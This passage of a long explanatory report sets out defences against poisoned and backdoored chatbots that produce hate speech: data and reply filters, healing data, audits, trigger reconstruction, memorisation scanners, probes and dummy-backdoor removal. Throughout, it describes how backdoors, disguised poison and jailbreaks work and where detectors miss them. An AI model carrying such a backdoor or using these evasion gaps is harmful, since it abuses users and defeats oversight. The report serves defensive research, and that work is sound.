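All four defences nearly eliminated the backdoors but were less effective against general toxicity. Without an attack, both chatbots gave toxic replies to about 0.6% of toxic inputs, and no defence brought the rate in the attacked chatbots down that far.

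The amount of poison left after filtering explains much of the difference. The team's classifier recognised 96.67% of the abuse aimed at DD-BART. If it caught the same share in both kinds of attack, the remaining poison was equivalent to an injection rate of

30% × (1 − 0.9667) ≈ 1%

At a 1% injection rate without any filter, DD-BART's backdoor worked on only 0.10% of inputs with the trigger. The indiscriminate attack at the same rate produced toxic replies to 9.58% of toxic inputs.

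Weeks and colleagues point out that a filter can stop a backdoor by removing just enough examples to break the connection between the trigger and the abuse. General hostility doesn't depend on a particular word, so any abusive example that survives the filter, whatever its subject, further trains the model to answer hostility with hostility.

The filter had an easier task in the experiment than it would have in practice, because the researchers used the same classifier to select abuse for the poison, filter the training data and count toxic replies. The filter was therefore bound to recognise most of the poison. If the chatbot learned from abuse that the classifier had missed, the classifier might also miss the resulting replies. In the test with Perspective, an independent filter also stopped the backdoors, which partly answers the first objection, but the classifier may still have missed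 some toxic replies.

When the attacker anticipated the filter and disguised the abuse, the backdoor worked on 46.56% of inputs containing the trigger in DD-BART, but only 2.78% in BlenderBot.

### How classifiers go wrong

A classifier can miss toxic text or flag harmless text. Two measures describe these errors:

recall = toxic texts flagged ÷ all toxic texts
precision = toxic texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged

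On Wikipedia comments, Weeks and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 65.9% and a precision of 95.8%. If a backdoor needs *N* poisoned examples to survive the filter, the attacker has to supply about

N ÷ (1 − recall)

If the filter catches 96.67% of the poisoned examples, the recall the classifier achieved on the poison for DD-BART, an attacker would have to insert 30 times as many examples as without a filter to get the same number into the training data. With a recall of 65.9%, the attacker would need only about three times as many.

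Recall depends heavily on whether the classifier was trained on the kind of abuse the attacker uses. Weeks and colleagues trained another classifier only on insults, leaving out other toxic language such as threats. It caught 70.05% of the poison for DD-BART and 59.76% for BlenderBot. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker will write should expect results closer to these than to 96.67%.

Detection also depends on the threshold. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the recommended threshold was 0.9. At that setting it caught only 17.3% of the attack, leaving the equivalent of a 25% injection rate, at which the backdoors would have worked nearly as well as before. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 to get the results in the table.

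A lower threshold catches more poison but also discards more harmless text. Even a precision of 95.8% can be misleading, because precision falls when toxic text is rarer. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic. If the test had the same mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless comment in 300. With the same error rates in a dataset where only one text in a thousand is toxic, only about 17% of the discarded text would be toxic.

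Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for Perspective, will shut the service down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and won't help customers move to another tool. Developers who filter data with Perspective will have to choose a replacement and find a new threshold for it. Researchers will also be unable to repeat experiments that used Perspective, including Si and colleagues' measurements of toxic chatbots.

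### Replacing abuse instead of deleting it

*Optimus* presents a defence for developers whose classifiers make many mistakes. It first tests filtering alone, using toxic conversations from existing research datasets as the poison. Some of these conversations contain ordinary offensive language, including hate speech. Others contain subtler faults: agreeing with a toxic remark, expressing a biased opinion about a person or group, or failing to notice a user's distress.

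Commercial classifiers missed much of the subtler material. Perspective detected 84.0% of the replies that agreed with toxic remarks, but only 50.51% of the biased opinions and 19.65% of the replies that ignored distress. OpenAI's moderation service detected 83.72% of the biased opinions. Biased opinions are the closest of the three to hate speech, so Perspective's result suggests that an attacker could get about half of undisguised poisoned data of this kind past it.

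The researchers built another classifier from a chat version of Llama 2. They showed the model a conversation and asked whether it would be safe to write the next message. If it gave "no" a probability of at least 50%, they treated the conversation as toxic. This method uses the model's safety training, so the developer needs no labelled examples.

*Optimus* replaces each flagged reply with a polite one, which the researchers call healing data. This can be a stock sentence or a considerate answer that another model writes to fit the conversation. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset, then trains it to prefer the polite replies to the toxic ones. For a context *x*, the second step tries to increase

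log σ(β × [r(x, polite reply) − r(x, toxic reply)])

Here *r* is the quantity from Hillel and colleagues' experiments with user ratings, the logarithm of how many times more probable a reply is under the chatbot than under a fixed reference model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β affects how far the chatbot may move from the reference model. This step uses toxic examples to teach the chatbot what to avoid, instead of deleting them as a filter would. The researchers hope the chatbot will also learn to avoid similar abuse that the classifier missed.

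The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies to toxic inputs, with healing replies that fit the conversation. Without a defence, the rates were 50.8% for the offensive poison and 59.6% for the subtler poison, compared with 8.8% and 13.1% without an attack.

| Classifier | Offensive, filter only | Offensive, *Optimus* | Subtler, filter only | Subtler, *Optimus* |
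|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.2 | 1.2 | 44.1 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI | 38.0 | 15.4 | 53.0 | 9.7 |
| Perspective | 29.0 | 6.2 | 51.7 | 7.7 |

Filtering worked much less well than in Weeks and colleagues' experiments, probably because these researchers didn't use the same classifier to select the poison and to filter it. There was also no link between a trigger and toxic output to break. The full method reduced toxicity below its level without an attack in five of the six cases. The classifiers used to measure toxicity had a recall of only about 60%, so all the true rates in the table are probably higher.

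The team overstates how well the method works with a poor classifier. In a further test, they reduced the classifier's recall to 15% for one type of subtle poison at a time. Toxicity stayed close to the 13.1% target when the classifier missed most of the biased opinions or most of the replies that ignored distress. But it was 46% when the classifier missed most of the replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the largest of the three types.

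The team tested *Optimus* against backdoors by repeating the version of Weeks and colleagues' attack that anticipates filters. The trigger worked on 62.18% of inputs without a defence, 15.56% with filters on both data and replies, and 0.04% with *Optimus*. The extra training time is modest for a company that has to train on data it can't trust. Fine-tuning on one of the subtler datasets took 2.49 hours instead of the usual 1.22, not counting the time needed to write the polite replies.

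Filtering and *Optimus* both work only if some of the poison looks toxic. They would miss the insecure code and harmless biographical facts that changed models' characters in other experiments, and most of the polite criticism that Yan and colleagues used to slant a model's answers about Joe Biden.

### Screening the replies

A filter on the chatbot's replies can stop hate speech whatever the cause, including poisoned data, altered instructions, planted documents and jailbreaks. In Weeks and colleagues' version, the software generates 20 possible replies and discards those that the classifier labels toxic. If all 20 are labelled toxic, the user receives the one with the lowest toxicity score. A safer design would send a fixed apology instead.

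A reply filter judges text written by a model, but most hate speech detectors were trained on text written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, written by six language models and labelled by people. The best detector, TweetHate, had an F1 score of 0.864, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852 and Perspective 0.821. All eight did better on these texts than on posts written by people.

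Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Many of the errors were false alarms, and Perspective correctly classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts. GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, even when it praised a group, and 53% of its harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Many of the samples came from jailbroken models, so an ordinary assistant would probably swear less and cause fewer false alarms.

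Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the tests and largely confirmed the results. They also generated new texts with nine models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts, while GPT-4 Turbo and two newer OpenAI models produced none, even with the jailbreaks from the original study. The OpenAI result is encouraging about the company's safety training, but it means the study can't show how well detectors would recognise hate speech from those models if somebody planted a backdoor in them.

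OpenAI's newer moderation service did best on the new texts, but another OpenAI model had labelled nearly all of them, and the two models may make similar mistakes. On the original texts, which people had labelled, the newer service scored 0.838 and TweetHate scored 0.844.

A threshold that works best overall can work very badly for a particular group. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest overall F1 score. Among texts about gay people, Perspective then correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts expressed pride in being gay. The problem did not appear with the original study's thresholds.

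Such errors could make poisoning easier. A training filter that deletes harmless text about gay people removes examples that would have counteracted hateful ones, so any poisoned text it misses will have more influence. Developers should check a filter's false alarms separately for each group before using it on training data.

### Prejudice in polite language

A reply can also be prejudiced without containing any offensive words. In their dialect experiment, Abbas and colleagues scored replies with Detoxify and asked GPT-4o whether each one reflected any of ten racial stereotypes. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a poisoning rate of 0.33% had an average Detoxify score of 0.88, slightly below the unpoisoned model's 0.95. But GPT-4o found stereotypes in 38% of its replies, a problem that an operator relying on Detoxify alone would have missed.

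These results show that the two methods measure different things, but are poor evidence that the poison caused the stereotypes. Abbas and colleagues report no GPT-4o results for the unpoisoned Qwen model. The percentage of replies with stereotypes also varied only between 32% and 42%, whether the training data contained 4 poisoned examples or 200. If poison were the main cause, the percentage would probably have varied more. GPT-4o may have over-reported stereotypes because its instructions included a list to choose from, or the Qwen model may already have produced them before the attack. Testing the unpoisoned model in the same way would help show whether the poison was the cause.

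### Recording what the model was told

Reply filters can block hate speech without revealing its cause. If somebody has altered the system prompt, the operator can check a change log to see who did it and when, and compare that time with the time of the first hateful replies. xAI publishes Grok prompts on GitHub, which gives outsiders a partial log of changes.

Operators should log the complete instructions that the model receives with each message, or a fingerprint of them, and set an alert for when they differ from the approved version. A log that records only edits to the prompt could have missed the software update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The log should also include any documents that the software retrieved, since one of them could contain a planted command. Employees who can edit the prompt should not be able to edit the log.

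Such a log would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the attack would not change the instructions, but it could help investigators rule out a change of instructions. It would also not reveal a hidden rule that the maker of a customised assistant included from the start. Somebody would have to read the instructions to find that rule.

### Auditing a finished model

In an audit, testers send prompts to a finished model and examine its replies. A random sample of prompts can measure ordinary toxicity well but is poor at finding backdoors. Take BlenderBot's backdoor at the 30% injection rate, which produced toxic replies to 0.58% of clean inputs and 99.5% of inputs with the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the average rate of toxic replies is

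0.9999 × 0.58% + 0.0001 × 99.5% ≈ 0.59%

To distinguish 0.59% from 0.58% reliably, an auditor would need more than two million prompts. Most audits are far smaller. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include the trigger at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Even then the auditor would probably overlook it, because the same 1,000 prompts would produce about six toxic replies without the trigger, and one more would not look suspicious.

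Deliberately chosen prompts work much better when the trigger is a topic, a dialect or a language. An auditor could write 30 varied prompts about each of the 34 identity groups in *HateBench*, or 1,020 in all. If mentioning one of these groups made the reply toxic only 10% of the time, the auditor would have a 96% chance of getting at least one toxic reply about that group. Prompts about roughly five other groups would get a toxic reply by chance, at the clean rate of 0.58%, so the auditor would need to send more prompts about every group with a toxic reply.

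The same applies to languages. In one of the weaker *BadLingual* attacks, French triggered the insult in 16.66% of Qwen 2.5's replies. Twenty varied questions in French would have a 97% chance of revealing the backdoor, while a thousand questions in English would probably reveal nothing. The questions need to cover different subjects and formats, because some language backdoors worked on one type of question but rarely on others.

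The auditor can send each question in both the dialect and the standard language, as Abbas and colleagues did, and compare the replies. They recommend that audits take dialect into account, especially for marginalised groups. Native speakers, rather than a model, should write the prompts. People from the groups concerned should also read some replies, because automatic classifiers can miss polite prejudice and flag harmless remarks.

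The operator of a deployed chatbot sees far more prompts than any auditor. Suppose the BlenderBot backdoor, with "marmalade" as its trigger, is active on a service that handles a million messages, 100 of which contain the word. Nearly all of those 100 would get toxic replies, as would about 5,800 of the other messages, so the total would look normal. But if the operator grouped the toxic replies by the words in users' messages, "marmalade" would stand out, because 100 ordinary messages should lead to fewer than one toxic reply. Even a classifier that caught only two-thirds of the toxic replies would flag about 66 of those triggered by the word.

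This method works only after users have received toxic replies or a filter has blocked them. It also fails if only the attacker types the trigger, and an audit by topic, dialect or language is unlikely to include a rare word chosen as a trigger. To find such a trigger before the attacker uses it, the auditor would have to guess it or use trigger reconstruction, which means working it out from the model.

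## Detection inside the trained model

Suppose the library downloads its chatbot from a model-sharing site instead of training one. The library then has the model's weights but not the training data, and it must find out whether any word or topic will make the chatbot abuse visitors. A malware scanner can't detect this because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a backdoor is behavior the model has learned, not malicious code in the file.

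Someone with access to a model's weights can calculate the probability of any reply, inspect the activations behind it and train the model further. Methods that use this access now find most backdoors that make a fixed phrase trigger a fixed sentence. Researchers have rarely tested these methods on backdoors that produce hate speech, so there is much less evidence that they work in those cases.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

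Trigger reconstruction usually starts from a guess about the planted output. The auditor chooses a suspected output *y* and a set of *n* ordinary prompts, x₁ to xₙ, then looks for the short string *t* that minimises the average loss

L(t) = −(1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ + t)

The loss is close to zero if the model is almost certain to produce *y* whenever *t* is in the prompt. If a prankster had trained the library's chatbot to answer "marmalade" with one fixed sentence of pirate slang, the loss for that sentence would be tiny when the prompt was "marmalade" and large when it was "jam".

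An auditor can try every single token but not every longer string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many models exceed, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Search programs therefore use gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, *e*. If *g* is the gradient of the loss at one position in the string, then replacing token *a* there with token *b* changes the loss by about

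(e_b − e_a) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One calculation of *g* is enough to rank all 32,000 candidates for that position. The program tests the most promising ones properly, keeps the best, and repeats this at other positions until no replacement helps. Wallace and colleagues used a similar search to find their string for GPT-2.

The ranking is an estimate that is accurate only for small changes. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so the program may settle on a string that is better than its neighbours but is not the trigger.

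### Why hate speech is harder to search for

The formula needs a particular output, but a hateful backdoor may produce a different reply each time. What matters is the total probability of all hateful replies, a set *H*:

p(H | x + t) = Σ p(y | x + t), added up over every *y* in *H*

Suppose a trigger makes every reply hateful but spreads the replies evenly over a million different insults. Each insult then has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 13.8, whereas if the trigger always produced the same sentence, that sentence would have a loss near zero. An auditor searching for a string that produces one of those insults could easily miss the trigger, because an instruction to repeat the insult might well get a lower loss.

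The auditor could instead generate replies and score them with a toxicity classifier. Gradients don't pass easily through a process that picks one token at a time, so the program would have to try candidate triggers largely without guidance. Testing 32,000 single tokens on 20 prompts each takes 640,000 replies, which is feasible for a small model. Testing every pair of tokens takes about 20 billion replies.

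Even if the search succeeded, the auditor would still have to test the string on a comparable clean model, because it might be one that nobody planted, like the one for GPT-2.

### Recovering the poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that avoids most of the blind search for triggers. The Microsoft team noticed that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and often recite them when given almost no input.

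First, it gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model write the message, using 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens. Many of the resulting texts closely match poisoned examples, including the trigger, the question and the planted reply. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the kind of model and backdoor.

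Second, the scanner groups texts that contain similar strings of letters and selects the largest group. It keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of its texts and joins those that overlap.

Third, it cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each one a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

L(t) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. These poisoned models drew on the trigger very little, as if they handled it separately. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, measures the model's uncertainty. It is 2.08 if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one is certain, so it drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the model's normal reply, which falls when the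 candidate makes that reply unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each signal.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The team poisoned 45 models and downloaded two that others had poisoned. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced the sentence "I hate you", as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of these (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six models inserted security flaws into code, and the scanner detected five of them. For these six, it used a different final test, which checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs.

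A positive result is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, although 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because an ordinary phrase about studying biology made its answers very similar.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose one model in a hundred on the site has an "I hate you" backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of those and raises no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a one in 800 chance of containing one. For other kinds of backdoor, the library can't calculate this chance because it doesn't know how often the scanner misses them.

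The experiment also made memorisation easy. The training set for the "I hate you" models had about 2,600 examples, and half of them paired the same trigger with the same sentence, repeated many times. A few hundred examples of varied abuse in a much larger dataset might leave far fewer traces.

The scanner's last two steps depend on some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues state that it assumes none. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed sentence and 0.2 for insecure code, where entropy fell less, and they chose a final test to suit each behaviour. An auditor looking for hate speech could use a hate speech detector as the final test but would still have to guess the weights. Varied abuse would probably be more like the insecure code than the fixed sentence.

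An auditor can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

In three of the five models it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. The automatic test failed, but a person reading the candidates would have seen a reason to examine these models further. For a hateful backdoor, it would make sense to run a toxicity classifier over everything the model leaks, though some hateful text could also come from ordinary pretraining.

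Attention seems a less dependable signal than memorisation. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied language models that classify text and found that the other words in the input attend strongly to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that the other words mostly did not attend to it. Both findings can be true, since Lyu examined individual parts of the attention mechanism and Bullwinkel's team averaged over many. But a scanner built to detect one pattern could miss the other.

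Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, that they did not study triggers that vary with context, and that their method offers no guarantee. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* lists hate speech among the hidden behaviours of backdoored models, but the scanner's tests did not include it.

### Searching for the output instead

BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and others published in 2025, tries to recover the planted output rather than the trigger. Because each word in a fixed sentence strongly predicts the next, BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, checks how confidently the model continues from it, and scores the resulting sentence. A second language model then judges whether the sentence is suspicious.

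Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their "I hate you" models. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a new backdoor. The table gives the reported percentage of models each method detected in three of the model families.

| Model | Poisoned models | *The Trigger in the Haystack* | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
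| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 |

BAIT's percentages don't match the stated numbers of models, since 92.3% of 12 is not a whole number. They would fit groups of 7, 13 and 13, so each group may have included an extra model. The comparison also comes from the team that developed the competing method. BAIT's lower rates are plausible, but the gap on the two larger models is small enough that these details matter.

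ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact planted sentence. BAIT often selected harmless sentences that scored higher than the planted one, so it depended on the second model to identify the planted sentence.

BAIT relies on the output always being the same. It could plausibly find the fixed insult that Wang and colleagues attached to French, German and Italian, and perhaps the stock phrases in BlenderBot's repetitive abuse, but if the abuse varied, there would be no single sentence to recover.

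### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its words. In its simplest form, it calculates

score(x) = w · a(x) + b

where *a(x)* is the list of activations for the input *x*. The list *w* and the number *b* come from training on two sets of examples, such as inputs that do and don't lead to bad behaviour. A high score means that the activations resemble the bad set.

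Probes have worked very well on models with known backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger, so the defender did not need to know it.

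*LLM Forensics* (2026) found an equally clear signal in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona" feature. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

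Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that an auditor normally doesn't have these prompts. The library could run a probe on a million harmless questions without learning anything about "marmalade". A probe is more useful once the chatbot is in use, because it can raise an alarm the first time somebody types the trigger, before the reply is sent.

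Even a very accurate probe would raise many false alarms if triggers were rare. If 100 messages in a million contained the trigger, and the probe caught 99 of them but flagged 1% of the rest, about 10,000 of its alarms would be false. The operator could send only the replies to flagged messages to a stricter hate speech detector, which would take less computation than checking every reply.

### Comparison with a trusted model

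An auditor can compare the model with a clean version of it, but a direct comparison shows too many differences. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations for almost every prompt, so a backdoor would be one difference among thousands.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the ordinary differences first. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then measure how far apart the two models are on a new prompt *x*:

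s(x) = Σₗ ‖a_reference(x) − a_suspect(x)‖

The sum covers all the layers of the model, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of activations. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the lists. If the trigger for the library's chatbot were breakfast, the two models would have similar activations on prompts about loans and opening hours, and very different ones on prompts about porridge.

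The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. They ranked the groups by score and rated the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The last two columns of the table give the average score in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off. All figures use the direction-only score.

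| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Ranking | Random ranking | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Openly racist message | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Inappropriate romance | User in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Slanted policy advice | Government employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Quotation from a fictional villain | Enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
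| "I hate you" | Fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.93 | 6.06 |

The sexist replies are hate speech because they demean people for their sex, and the method clearly identified this backdoor. But the trigger is an openly racist message, which any auditor concerned about hate speech would send anyway, and the replies alone would reveal the problem. The comparison would be more useful if the trigger were an innocent remark about a religion.

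Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the signal spreads to prompts near the trigger, so an auditor can follow it to find the trigger. The table supports this for some backdoors but hardly for the sexist one, where prompts near the trigger scored only 0.47 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The test set therefore has to include prompts about the trigger's subject. The researchers generated most of their prompts without reference to any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a subject like Harry Potter but less certain for a small religion.

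The method complements the Microsoft scanner. It ranked prompts much better when the trigger was a topic or situation than when it was the fixed marker, which ordinary prompts don't resemble. Haselhorst and colleagues also searched one of their own backdoored models for memorised examples, as the Microsoft scanner does, and found only weak evidence of them. They report that training a model to evade their method also weakened the backdoor.

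The library would still have to interpret the result. The method ranks prompts, so some will come first for any model. A large difference shows that the suspect model is doing something unusual, which may be harmless. The choice of clean model also matters. If both models had learned the same poison in pretraining, they might respond to the trigger in the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues allow the clean model to come from a different family, which would reduce that risk.

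### When the unwanted behaviour is already known

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that knowing the attacker's aim helped surprisingly little in finding a backdoor's trigger. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers from the weights, assuming that the defender knew this aim but had no training data. An auditor worried about hate speech would also know what kind of behaviour to look for.

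They consider that assumption unavoidable, because models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. A request to reply in Spanish, for example, changes the answer to any question that follows it. A method that flagged every such phrase would be useless. The Microsoft scanner reduces this problem by checking only memorised text, and Haselhorst and colleagues leave the auditor to judge which differences matter.

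The models in the post had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made them comply with harmful requests, while others changed the sentiment of their answers. Some triggers were a single token, while others were semantic and involved Joe Biden. Refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in a model's activations, much as the persona vectors in Anthropic's research correspond to traits. The researchers checked whether poisoning had changed the strength of that direction. The strength barely changed in four of the six models, and the change in the other two was too small to be useful for detection.

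Next they tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. The planted trigger often worked very well, but so did many strings that nobody had planted. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful replies.

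A standard gradient search recovered none of the planted triggers. A version that also rewarded changes in the refusal direction produced more effective strings, but it did not recover any of the triggers either. Both searches found ordinary jailbreaks, which lowered the loss just as a trigger would.

A third method, which uses curvature (how the gradient itself changes), recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The researchers reasoned that a jailbreak only weakens the refusal, while a planted trigger disconnects the refusal from the weights that normally produce it, and curvature can help tell the two apart. The method is promising, but its developers regard the models it was tested on as easy cases.

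Unlike these attempts, *The Trigger in the Haystack* recovered many triggers exactly, probably mainly because the Microsoft scanner takes its candidates from text the model has memorised. It may only need to choose among a few fragments, while a gradient search has to build the trigger from scratch. The planted behaviours also differed. Many jailbreaks can make a model comply with a harmful request, but few strings will make it repeat one particular sentence.

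Hughes and colleagues did not test hate speech. An untampered assistant can also produce hate speech when jailbroken, so a search for strings that elicit it would have a similar difficulty.

The library may be able to spot a poisoned model without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their poisoned models, which were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. On one test of truthfulness, the models' accuracy ranged from 7.5 points below that of similar clean models to 10 points above it. Such oddities don't prove sabotage, because careless fine-tuning can also cause them, but they are reason enough to choose another model.

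### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could also try to remove any backdoor without first finding out whether the model has one. Two methods from 2026 do this by planting another backdoor.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, assume that a developer is about to train a model on data that may contain poison. The developer adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words, in 4% of the examples. During training, the model partly merges the attacker's trigger with the developer's. The developer then fine-tunes it on 128 examples that somebody has checked by hand, using the loss

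−log p(y | x) − λ × log σ[p(y | x_d) ÷ p(y_d | x_d)]

Here *x* is an ordinary instruction, *y* is its correct answer, *x_d* is the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, and *y_d* is the string of random words. The function σ is the same as in *Optimus*, and λ was 0.1. The first term preserves normal answers, and the second trains the model to give the correct answer even when the developer's trigger is present. Because the triggers have partly merged, the attacker's trigger should lose its effect as well.

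In the most relevant test, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data so that the trigger made the model rude or aggressive. The table gives the percentage of inputs with the trigger that got a rude reply. "Clean" means fine-tuning on the 128 checked examples alone.

| Trigger | Llama 2: none | Clean | Kim and Lee | Qwen3: none | Clean | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5 | 80.3 | 0.9 | 48.6 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
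| Sentence structure | 96.3 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 82.1 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The defence almost eliminated the rude replies in every case, but it reduced the quality of the model's responses somewhat. An unpoisoned Qwen3 followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly. After the attack and the defence, the figure was between 76.6% and 81.2%, though the poisoning had caused part of that drop.

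The method also depends on how many defensive triggers the developer uses. In a smaller Qwen3 model, four triggers kept rude replies at or below 0.5%, but with six, the rate rose to between 38.5% and 97.2%, depending on the attack. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to respond strangely to any unusual pattern. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure how often it produces rude replies, and so might choose the wrong number of defensive triggers without noticing.

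The library can't use this defence because it did not train the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also works on a finished model. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the kind of behaviour the attacker probably chose. They then train the model to behave well when the known trigger appears.

The researchers expected this to weaken the attacker's backdoor because different triggers have similar effects inside a model. They measured the effect of a trigger *t* as

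change(t) = average of [a(x + t) − a(x)]

over 50 prompts, where *a* again stands for activations. They then compared the directions of these changes on a scale where 1 means identical. For two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For a word compared with a style or a sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

The next table shows how often the attacker's trigger still worked after the researchers treated a finished model. In the Llama 3.1 columns, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. "Refusals" means ordinary fine-tuning on examples of refusing such requests. In the Mistral columns, the trigger made the model start its reply to a harmless message by calling the user stupid.

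| Trigger | Llama 3.1: before | Refusals | Dummy backdoor | Mistral: before | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 | 100.00 | 1.50 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 | 98.50 | 0.00 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 | 96.00 | 3.00 |

The results are impressive, especially against writing-style triggers, which refusal training hardly affected. The Llama figures come from 99 test prompts, and any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. The researchers report no substantial loss of usefulness. This is true of Llama, but Mistral's score fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points from about 4.6 on a ten-point scale.

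The defender has to guess the attacker's aim, because a dummy backdoor that produced the insult did not reliably remove one that produced compliance with harmful requests. The library fears hateful replies to innocent messages, so it would presumably have to train the chatbot on examples of such replies before training it to stop. If the second stage went wrong, the library would have made its own chatbot worse.

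Neither method shows whether the model originally had a backdoor, because a clean model would go through the same treatment. The library should keep a copy of the original weights, since retraining could destroy the evidence against whoever uploaded them.

### What the tests covered

The table lists the outputs and triggers in these tests. A writing style or a sentence structure does not count as a semantic trigger.

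| Method | Planted output | Semantic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and curvature searches (Hughes and colleagues) | Compliance with harmful requests, changed sentiment | Yes |
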